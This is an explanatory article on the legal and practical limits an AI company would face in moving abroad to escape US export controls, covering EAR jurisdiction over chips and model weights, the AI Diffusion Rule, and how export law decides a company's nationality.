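# Moving an AI company abroad to escape export controls: legal and practical limits

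## What it would mean to move an AI company abroad

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, and who abroad may have them. The United States wrote most of its controls for weapons and for civilian products with military uses. Since 2022 it has also used them to restrict the chips that train AI, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it applied them to two finished AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the San Francisco company Anthropic. A frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, might respond by leaving the country.

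A frontier AI developer's charter, managers, servers, staff and bank accounts can be in different places under different laws, and some of what it depends on belongs to other companies. It is therefore not obvious what moving the company abroad would involve.

### The parts of the company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned Nasdaq listing, lists Delaware as the company's place of incorporation and San Francisco as its headquarters, for example. The place of incorporation is the state or country whose law created the company and governs the relations between its directors and shareholders. The headquarters is where the people who run the company work. A company can change one without changing the other. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a Delaware form in which directors must balance shareholders' profit against a stated public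 purpose. If a foreign company became Anthropic's parent, the shareholders would own shares in the parent, and the founders would have to recreate the public-benefit duty there under foreign law or leave the parent without it.

A company can also move its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the code for the model's architecture together are the entire working model, so anyone who has both can run it. Because weights are a file, a company can send a copy abroad and keep the original. This makes them the easiest of its valuable assets to move, but also the hardest to take back.

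Chips, by contrast, are hard to move. They are heavy, they sit in data centres that take years to build, and the developer often does not own them. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A developer cannot ship rented chips to Europe; it can only stop renting them, and even that may be expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion of money on hand.

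Each employee would have to agree to move and would need the right to work in the new country. Some of Anthropic's staff are already foreigners in the United States. US immigration authorities approved 219 of its workers for H-1B visas, which are temporary permits for specialised jobs, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). The company could send money abroad in seconds if a bank agreed to handle the transfer. Customers would not need to move, because they use the model over the internet, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

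### Four kinds of move

The smallest change is to give the company a new legal parent abroad. Shareholders swap their shares in the Delaware company for shares in a new company in, say, London, and the Delaware company continues to operate as the new company's subsidiary. Employees stay where they are, and the servers keep the same owner.

A change of headquarters goes further because the chief executive, senior managers and board meetings move abroad permanently. Some US rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, and moving it abroad does not always help the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts recipients if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States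 and the exporter files certain reports. A developer that moved its head office to London would lose that exemption for any data centre it had in Malaysia.

A company can move abroad gradually, with no specific departure date. It might hire its next thousand researchers in London and Zurich, put its next data centres in Norway or the Gulf, and after some years do most of its work outside the United States. It may remain incorporated and headquartered in the United States throughout.

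The most drastic option is to leave the US assets behind. The founders, and anyone willing to follow them, would go abroad and start again without the chips, the model weights or most of the money. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this "cut losses and escape" and argues that the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead of everyone else.

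That essay mainly argues that the US government could and probably would block a departure. It counts a move as real only if it ends Washington's leverage over the company. Chips, employees, money and intellectual property would all have to go, and a developer that still rented from American cloud providers would not qualify. This demanding standard suits a company in open conflict with its government. A company that wants relief from one particular rule might need to move much less, or might find that no move helps.

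### What a company might want to escape

An AI developer's most direct grievance is export controls on its own models. Under them it loses foreign customers and may have to bar its foreign employees from their own work. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* tied the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI to worldwide adoption of their best models, and quoted Deutsche Bank strategist Jim Reid on the risk to buyers: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Whether such a control applies depends mostly on where the weights are, where they came from, who will receive them and for what use.

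Moving abroad could free an AI company from domestic safety rules that depend on where it develops its models, but not from those that depend on where it sells them. In mid-2026 the federal safety rules were still thin. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) describes a June executive order that called on leading developers to share frontier models with the government for a voluntary cybersecurity review, and a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act from members of the House of Representatives. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. However, not every developer wants to avoid such rules. Days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on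 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

The remaining motive is to escape pressure over military or government use. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic disputed the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, and the government tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. Rahman reports that in the October prospectus Anthropic told investors its political positions could expose it to selective investigations, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government can apply this pressure through contracts, visas and official discretion. Employing people in London would remove most of the force of a visa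 threat, but it wouldn't help with a procurement ban, since the Pentagon can refuse a British supplier as easily as a Californian one.

The ways of moving a company abroad don't always address the motives for moving. If a developer only sets a London parent above its Delaware company, all three grievances remain, because the weights are still on American servers, the researchers still hold American visas and the product is still on sale to Americans. If it sends its research staff to London instead, the visa problem shrinks, but the staff will need the weights, and export law covers every copy sent to them across the border.

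### Export control from the beginning

An export licence is a government's permission for a transaction involving a specific item, recipient and use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for civilian items that also have military or security uses. BIS also writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and employs its own agents and analysts to enforce them. Much of its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons, and the Treasury runs one for sanctions.

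An exporter has to determine whether its item is "subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)", meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over it, and then, separately, whether it needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or are made using American technology. Published information and most published software fall outside it, so a developer that has already posted its weights on the open internet is in a different legal position from one that keeps them private.

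Only some items subject to the EAR need an export licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number, such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going. Any item, listed or not, may also need a licence because of who will receive it or how they plan to use it.

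Suppose an engineer sends a file of model weights from a server in San Francisco to colleagues in the same company's London office. The file was already subject to the EAR because it was in the United States. Sending it is an export, which the regulations define as a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner". The definition doesn't require a sale and has no exception for transfers within a company.

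Whether the engineer needs a licence has changed more than once. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of December 2026, the list has no entry specifically for model weights, so the file can ordinarily go to London without a licence unless another entry covers it. The file remains subject to the EAR, so BIS can impose a licence requirement on it again.

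The quickest way to do so is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment period. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. If the engineer's file had held the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, sending it to London without a licence would have been lawful that morning and an offence that night.

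American jurisdiction continues after the file arrives. Forwarding it from the London office to Paris is a reexport. Handing it to another British company, or putting it to a new end use, is an in-country transfer. Showing controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in London can count as a deemed reexport to Canada, although the regulations exempt many releases to a company's regular employees.

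A company can export technology without sending it out of San Francisco. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a British researcher on a work visa opens the weights in California, for example, they have been exported to Britain. This would not apply if the researcher had a green card, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents, U.S. citizens and certain people with protected status. Companies formed outside the United States are also foreign persons, so a new London parent would be one from the day it was created.

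Sending an unclassified file is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But if the London staff decrypt it, that release needs whatever authorisation an ordinary export would have needed.

A customer in London who asks the model a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. For years, BIS held that remote use of software on an American server was not an export as long as the user could not download the software or receive any code. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position through several advisory opinions. The letter to Anthropic rested on the opposite view, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

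### Why the question became practical in 2026

AI companies had threatened to relocate before, mostly as a bargaining move against regulation. The June letter gave them a concrete reason to consider it. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, and governments abroad discovered how much depended on a decision in Washington. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Austria had urged the European Union to explore hosting the company inside the bloc. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, ending the emergency in under three weeks. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the withdrawal letter named exports, reexports, in-country transfers, deemed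 exports and deemed reexports. The department could still impose a similar requirement by letter, and the November rule on chips then made a company's headquarters matter more.

Whether a frontier developer could escape these controls by moving depends on how far US jurisdiction extends to chips, software and weights abroad, and on what makes a company legally American. It also depends on whether the June order had a sound legal basis and whether a president could stop a departure already under way. A company that overcame those obstacles would still face a tax bill and need to secure chips and computing power while based abroad. Its American employees would remain bound by US law wherever they worked, and it would need a host country whose own rules it could accept. Other companies and projects, American and Chinese, have already moved to avoid export controls, and their experience is the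 best available evidence of whether moving works.

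## How US export law follows chips, software and model weights across borders

Most of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items. An item can be a physical product such as a chip, software, or "technology", which in export law means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Whether the EAR cover an item usually doesn't depend on who owns it, so they still cover any such item a company takes with it when it leaves the United States. Items the company makes after the move are more likely to fall outside the EAR.

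### How an item comes under the EAR

Section 734.3 of the regulations, as published by BIS, lists what is subject to the EAR, starting with all items in the United States, including goods in a foreign trade zone or in transit between two other countries. Suppose a French developer trains a model in Paris and keeps a backup of the weights on a rented server in Virginia. The backup is subject to the EAR while it is there, even if no American worked on the model, and sending it back to Paris is an export.

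Items of US origin are subject to the EAR "wherever located", with no time limit, even after a sale, a merger or a change of headquarters. A copy of a file keeps the origin of the original, so a developer that uploads its US-origin weights to Norway and wipes its servers in California still holds a US-origin item. Section 734.3 contains no test for the origin of a file that engineers in several countries produced together. Origin is easier to establish for a chip, which is made in a particular factory. If a model's training began in Oregon and finished in Norway, lawyers would have to argue about its origin from the facts.

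The other two routes cover items made outside the US. Under the de minimis rule, such an item is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item is subject to the EAR because of how it was made, even if it contains nothing American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a direct product as the immediate product of using some technology or software. If a German factory builds a laser from American blueprints, the laser is a direct product of the blueprints. The EAR can also cover what a plant makes when the plant itself, or a major component of it, is the direct product of American technology. Advanced chips from factories in Taiwan come under US jurisdiction this way, because those factories rely on American equipment.

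Section 734.9 contains several foreign direct product rules, each of which typically has a product scope and a destination scope. The product scope lists the American technology, software or equipment that counts, and the kinds of foreign-made item that the rule covers. The destination scope lists where the item must be going, or who must be involved in the deal. An item has to fall within both scopes, so the German laser could be subject to the EAR when shipped to one country but not when shipped to another. A product that no rule covers is outside the EAR, even if its maker relied heavily on American tools. BIS can add more rules, as it did for semiconductor manufacturing in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

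### Counting American content

For most destinations, the de minimis rule does not bring a foreign-made item under the EAR if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for the few countries that the US government lists as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran. The exporter compares the value of American parts with that of the foreign machine that contains them, American software with the foreign program, and American technology with the foreign technology.

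An American component counts as "controlled" only if exporting it by itself to the finished item's destination would require a licence. The controlled share of a product changes with the destination, so a company can't rely on one percentage everywhere.

Suppose a Zurich company sells an engineering program for $1,000,000. The program includes an American software module worth $180,000, which would need an export licence for China or Iran but not for Canada.

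| Destination | Controlled US content | Limit | Subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $0 (0%) | 25% | No |
| China | $180,000 (18%) | 25% | No |
| Iran | $180,000 (18%) | 10% | Yes |

If the program's market price fell to $600,000 while the module kept its value, the American share would rise to 30% and the Chinese sale would come under the EAR too, even though the code had not changed. If the Zurich company sent the module by itself to China, the EAR would apply whatever the percentage, because the module on its own is a US-origin item.

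Some American content counts in any amount. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology is subject to the EAR however small the American part is. The November 2026 chip rule also removes the de minimis allowance for advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to certain data centres with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the controls still apply when the American chip is inside a foreign server. A company that mixes American technology into its own must also file a one-time report before it can rely on the de minimis limit.

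The method works well for machinery such as servers, whose parts an engineer can list and price, but badly for model weights, because nobody can identify which numbers in the file came from American training, let alone price them.

### Publication

Information and software fall outside the EAR if they are published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website or placing them in a public library is enough. Similar exclusions apply to the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses and the information in open patent applications. None of these exclusions covers chips.

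If a developer posts its model weights for anyone to download, the weights permanently stop being subject to the EAR, whether the developer is American or French. People in any country can then copy them, train them further and pass them on without BIS's permission, although US sanctions may still restrict some of those dealings. The developer needs to check its own terms of use, because many models that companies call "open" come with a licence agreement. An agreement that stops users from passing the weights on could disqualify them from this exclusion from the EAR.

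Publishing the weights is therefore a more reliable way out of the EAR than moving abroad, and the developer can do it without leaving the United States. But it is almost useless for a company that makes its money by keeping its weights private, because competitors could run the model the same day.

The exclusion also covers only what the developer published. If an engineer in California further trains a published model on company data and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States. If an engineer in London does the same, the new weights are probably not subject to the EAR, because the published base adds no controlled American content.

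A lawyer could also argue that private weights were never subject to the EAR. Information that doesn't meet the regulations' definition of technology isn't subject to them, and they define software as programs. A file of weights is a long list of numbers, which on this argument is not a program and doesn't tell anyone how to develop, make or use anything. BIS took the opposite view in 2025, when it put weights on its control list as technology, and a developer that ignored BIS's view would be taking a large risk. But BIS has since removed that entry, so the current list no longer directly contradicts the argument.

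### Three sets of weights

If an American developer trains a model in Oregon, copies the weights to a data centre in Norway and then moves its headquarters to London, the Norwegian copy is still subject to the EAR because it is of US origin. It remains subject to the EAR when the company sends it to London, and when the London company sells it to a buyer in Germany.

Those transfers normally need no licence today, because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The company would still need a licence to send weights to an embargoed country, a weapons programme or a party on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that may not receive EAR items without one. Outside cases like these, even a sale to a private company in Shanghai might not require a licence, even though the same regulations strictly control the chips that trained the model. BIS could impose a licence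 requirement within a day by sending the company a letter.

Suppose the London company trains a new model from scratch in Norway. Its engineers write the code there and rent chips designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan. The chips are subject to the EAR, but the weights appear not to be. They have never been in the United States and are not of US origin. They contain no American parts to count, because a chip isn't a component of the file it helped to compute. No general foreign direct product rule now covers model weights. Some narrower rules cover almost anything a foreign company makes with certain American technology if it is going to particular listed companies, so a sale to Huawei, for example, would need a closer look. Otherwise the company needs no US export licence for these weights, even though it used to be American.

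This is the best result that a developer that emigrates can currently get under export law. It assumes that the chips reached Norway lawfully and that nobody brought the old code.

In practice the company would badly want its old training software, its notes on failed experiments and its earlier models, because they let it build the next model without repeating every mistake. All of this is US-origin software or technology, so sending it from London to Norway is a reexport, which again normally needs no licence.

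If the Norwegian team runs American training code to produce new weights, the weights don't contain the code, but they may well be its direct product in the ordinary sense of the words. That would make them subject to the EAR only if a foreign direct product rule covered them. They are probably not subject to the EAR today, so they need no licence for an ordinary sale.

The answer is less certain if the team starts from an American base model and trains it further. After light fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular task or style, BIS would have a good case that the file is still the American model. It would then be subject to the EAR but, like the original, would normally need no licence. After several months of heavy retraining, the model looks more like a mix of foreign and American technology, to which the de minimis rule applies. Under that rule, the American base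 counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence for the same destination. It wouldn't need one for Paris, so the retrained model could go there without being subject to the EAR.

However, if BIS put the most capable base models back on the control list, the American part of the model would become controlled content even if the file hadn't changed. The company would then have to show that that part made up no more than a quarter of the model's value, which would be hard if most of the model's abilities came from the original training.

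### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, or BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), contained the only general control BIS has written on model weights. It classed them as computer technology, under list entry 4E091. Exporting, reexporting or transferring weights covered by the entry would have required a licence for every destination, including Britain and Canada.

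The entry applied to unpublished weights from models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control did not cover open-weight models, regardless of size.

The threshold could also rise, because a note to the entry exempted any model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model. If a Chinese laboratory released an open model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed American models trained with less would no longer be controlled. In effect, BIS would not restrict abilities that anyone could already download.

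Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence, as long as they kept them in a secure facility outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Their permanent employees could work with the weights whatever their nationality. For a company headquartered anywhere else, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence.

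The list of partners included Britain, France, Germany and Norway, but not Austria, Switzerland, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. A developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to London would have kept fairly easy access to its own American weights, while one that moved to Vienna would have faced a presumption of denial. The Vienna company would also have had trouble renting computers, because BIS told cloud providers to treat a request to train such a model for a company from a country outside the list as a warning sign. If the customer later exported the weights without a licence, the provider could be helping it to break the law.

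The most ambitious part of the rule covered weights trained abroad. BIS adapted the foreign direct product test for factories to data centres, treating the chips as major components. If a foreign data centre used advanced chips that were subject to the EAR to produce weights covered by 4E091, the weights were also subject to the EAR, wherever they went next. The same rule extended US jurisdiction over advanced foreign-made chips to every destination, if their makers had used American technology or equipment from a long list. Together, the two provisions meant that a model trained in Norway on chips made in Taiwan could fall under US export law because the chipmaker had used American technology.

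Under that rule, the London company's new Norwegian model would have been subject to the EAR if its training passed the threshold. So would the model of a purely Norwegian company with no American staff, code or investors. The weights would have stayed subject to the EAR after fine-tuning or quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to shrink it), because BIS expressly included both. A developer could have avoided the rule by training on chips outside the EAR, if it could find enough of them.

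The rule would also have restricted a gradual departure. It offered large data centre operators a general approval, called universal validated end-user status, to build in many countries without a separate licence each time. An American company with this status could not have placed more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States. Moving its headquarters to London would have removed that cap, but the company would still have had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries.

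Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave the instruction. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

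When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models by letter in June, US regulations already included a worldwide licence requirement for advanced closed weights, but the department had told its officials to ignore it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November but kept the worldwide reach over chips, so the first legal link between American technology and foreign weights remains.

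The rule is good evidence of how far BIS thought its powers extended, but BIS never enforced it, so it is weak evidence of what a court would accept. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) says the Export Control Reform Act authorises controls on "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction". A foreign developer could argue that a calculation done in Norway by non-Americans doesn't meet that description merely because of the chips used. BIS could answer that it had used foreign direct product rules long before Congress passed the act in 2018, and that Congress chose not to stop it. BIS's argument seems stronger the more weights resemble the output of a factory, but the developer would dispute that resemblance.

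BIS could bring back a similar rule quickly, because the act allows it to change the regulations without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can also use a temporary series of control list entries, which includes software and technology, for items it hasn't yet decided how to classify. A new rule could cover weights that already existed the next time their owner sent them across a border. The London company can train its model in Norway today without the EAR applying, but that could change later.

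In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients that the policy concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials, and advised them to prepare for licensing. The Trump administration dropped the rule within four months, but by June 2026 it had restricted two American models by letter. The concerns had persisted as the firm predicted, though the control took a different form than it expected.

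BIS would also find a rule harder to enforce in Norway than to write. If a developer there has no money, staff or customers in the United States, BIS has few ways to punish it directly. Its main leverage would be the supply of chips.

### When the law follows the company

Lawyers often say that export law follows the item and not the company, which fairly describes how the EAR establish jurisdiction. Jurisdiction depends mainly on where an item is, where it came from, what it contains and how it was made, and a change of owner or head office affects none of these. Some foreign direct product rules are exceptions, because they apply only when a particular company, or a company from a particular country, is party to the deal.

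The identity of the parties often decides whether an export is licensed. The letter to Anthropic, for instance, restricted that company's models but left its competitors free to export theirs. If Anthropic had set up a new parent company in London that month, the letter would not have been addressed to the parent. But the weights would still have been of US origin, and the department could have written to the parent as well.

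BIS can also act against a company directly. Its jurisdiction covers activities as well as items, and BIS counts among those activities anything a US or foreign person does in breach of an order under the EAR. A denial order, for example, typically bars a named person or company from taking part in transactions with items subject to the EAR. A London developer under such an order could not lawfully buy American chips that other firms in the city could buy freely.

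The Entity List has a similar effect, because suppliers anywhere need a licence to send a listed company items that are subject to the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, which would stop a listed company from buying through a subsidiary. BIS then suspended this change, currently until 10 January 2027. Separate rules limit what Americans may do for certain foreign projects, sometimes even when no item subject to the EAR is involved.

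Whether an advanced chip needs a licence can depend on the buyer's home country as well as the delivery address. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS kept enforcing it while leaving the rest of that rule unenforced. A Chinese company's London subsidiary therefore needs a licence for a chip that a British company in London might receive without one.

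## How the law decides which country a company belongs to

The licence rules for advanced chips depend partly on a company's home country. To decide which country that is, courts and governments may look at where the company is incorporated, where its managers run it, who owns it or who controls it. The same company can be British by one test and American by another, so a developer that wants to stop being American needs to know which test applies to the rule it wants to escape.

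### Incorporation, management, ownership and control

Incorporation is the simplest test because it requires checking only one certificate. The leading authority is the Barcelona Traction case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company supplied electricity in Spain but was incorporated in Toronto, and Belgium argued that most of its shareholders were Belgian. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The judges rejected the claim because the right to protect a company normally belongs to the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, which was Canada. However, the case was about which government may bring a claim for a company, and a government that wants to regulate a company can choose a different test.

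In Hertz v. Friend (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where its senior officers direct and coordinate its work. Californians suing Hertz over their wages had argued that it was California, where the car rental company had about a fifth of its staff and revenue. Hertz's evidence suggested that its nerve center was its head office in New Jersey, but the court sent the case back so that the Californians could contest this under the new test. The court added that a mail drop or a bare office with a computer would not count as a nerve center.

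German courts have traditionally used a similar idea, the real seat test, which applies the law of the country where a company has its central management. The European Court of Justice limited this test in the Überseering case of 2002. German judges had refused to let a Dutch company sue because its management had moved to Germany and it had not re-formed under German law. The European court held that Germany had to recognise the company, but the ruling protects only companies formed inside the European Union. Since Brexit, an English company run from Berlin can't rely on it.

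Ownership and control matter most in wartime and in sanctions law. In 1916 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a claim against Daimler by Continental Tyre, an English company. Germans owned all but one of Continental's shares, and its directors lived in Germany. The Lords ruled that an English company could have enemy status if the people who actually controlled it were enemies.

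The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, applies a similar test in its Cuba sanctions. OFAC's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* includes any organisation, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or companies own or control. A British subsidiary of an American company therefore comes under the Cuba embargo. Under most other OFAC sanctions, a company is also covered if sanctioned parties own half or more of it, regardless of who runs it. US tax law has a separate test that can treat a parent company incorporated abroad as American.

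### US persons and foreign persons

US export law mainly uses incorporation to decide whether a company is a US person. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a company organised under federal or state law is a US person, and so is "any person in the United States" (text reproduced online by CustomsMobile). The definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) adds the foreign branches of American companies (quoted in a compliance guide by Junker & Douglas).

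A branch is part of the company itself, so the London branch of a Delaware company is a US person. If the Delaware company creates a separate English company to run that office, the English company is not a US person, even if the staff stay the same and the Delaware company owns every share.

ECRA defines "US person" more broadly for its antiboycott rules than for its export controls. The antiboycott rules stop American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, and their definition includes foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls in fact. Congress left that wording out of the export control definition, so BIS would struggle to argue that American ownership alone makes a foreign company a US person.

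Whether a company is a US person matters because a US person may need a licence to support certain foreign projects, such as a missile programme or an advanced chip factory in China, even if nothing it supplies is subject to the EAR. This requirement does not apply to a foreign subsidiary acting outside the United States, although it still applies to any Americans on its staff.

Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university researchers, describes a foreign person as an individual or entity that is not a US person. That distinction works for most companies, but an English company with an office in San Francisco appears, on the wording of the definitions, to be both. It is a foreign person because it was formed in England, and it appears to be a US person because its office is "in the United States". The company would have to follow the rules for US persons at that office, and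 an American supplier might still need an export licence to show it controlled technology.

### What BIS means by "headquartered"

BIS added a headquarters test to its chip rules in October 2023. Until then, the controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could try to buy them through a subsidiary in another country. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export licensing, said the test was meant to stop companies from countries of concern from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches (talk reported in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*).

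The test changed how BIS handled applications as well as who had to apply. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which introduced the test, a local company in Dubai that needed a licence for advanced chips could expect to get one, while a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary could expect a refusal for the same chips.

Much therefore depends on the word "headquartered", which BIS does not define in its published guidance on the test. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not explain how to tell where a company is headquartered. BIS also leaves the term undefined in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the answers it published with the AI Diffusion Rule.

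BIS's use of the word "headquartered" gives some guidance. In the 2023 answers, it considered a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." or an allied country that wanted a Chinese manufacturer to make parts for its chipmaking machines. BIS said the company could use a temporary licence reserved for businesses with headquarters in those countries, so its presence in China did not make it a Chinese company.

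A January 2025 rule for chip factories set separate conditions for a chip designer's headquarters, its location and its ultimate parent. According to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, a designer could qualify as "authorized" only if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a close US ally. Neither the designer's location nor its ultimate parent's headquarters could be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

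"Headquartered" also cannot simply mean "incorporated", because the test would then miss some of the buyers it is most obviously meant to cover. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from China.

The most natural reading is that a company's headquarters is where its senior managers actually run it, which is close to the "nerve center" test in Hertz. That case interpreted a statute about access to federal courts, so it doesn't bind BIS, but a judge with no definition of headquarters to apply would probably start from a similar idea. Under this reading, a developer could not move its headquarters to London by renting a boardroom there and flying its directors in four times a year. A company whose chief executive worked in London while the heads of research, finance and sales stayed in San Francisco would be harder to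 classify.

The meaning of "ultimate parent" is also uncertain in some cases. It ordinarily means the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a Singapore company belongs to a Hong Kong company that belongs to a Beijing company, the Beijing company is the ultimate parent. The BIS guidance on the headquarters test does not settle whether a shareholder with 40% of the shares and the power to appoint the board is a parent, or whether an investment fund can be one.

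BIS has referred to ownership and control separately from headquarters in other rules. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes a January 2026 rule that requires an independent laboratory to test certain chips before they go to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in the parties to the sale, and not be controlled by a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If "headquartered" covered ownership and control, BIS would not have needed the extra conditions. The November 2026 chip rule also makes exporters and data centres check whether people in those countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS seems to regard ownership and control as evidence of who the parent is, even though the licence requirement depends on headquarters.

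This uncertainty hurts the buyer. Under BIS guidance on preventing chip diversion, a seller that cannot determine where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered has a red flag that it must resolve before shipping. A seller that guesses wrong could face a penalty, so it may refuse to supply a developer with an ambiguous head office even when the law would allow the sale.

### The Affiliates Rule

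In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions of the Entity List, and of a similar list of military buyers, to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule depends only on ownership and does not give a company a nationality. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS modelled it on OFAC's 50 percent rule.

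Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that the stakes of different listed parties are added together. If two unrelated listed companies own 30% and 25% of a Singapore developer, the restrictions apply because their combined stake is 55%.

The restrictions can also apply through indirect ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a developer. The developer is restricted even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), because the holding company becomes restricted first and then counts as a restricted owner of the developer. A listed company that owned 49% of the developer directly would fall short of the threshold, even if it could appoint every director.

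The rule is not in force as of December 2026. BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, although Thompson Hine notes that the suspension applied to all countries. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through 10 January 2027.

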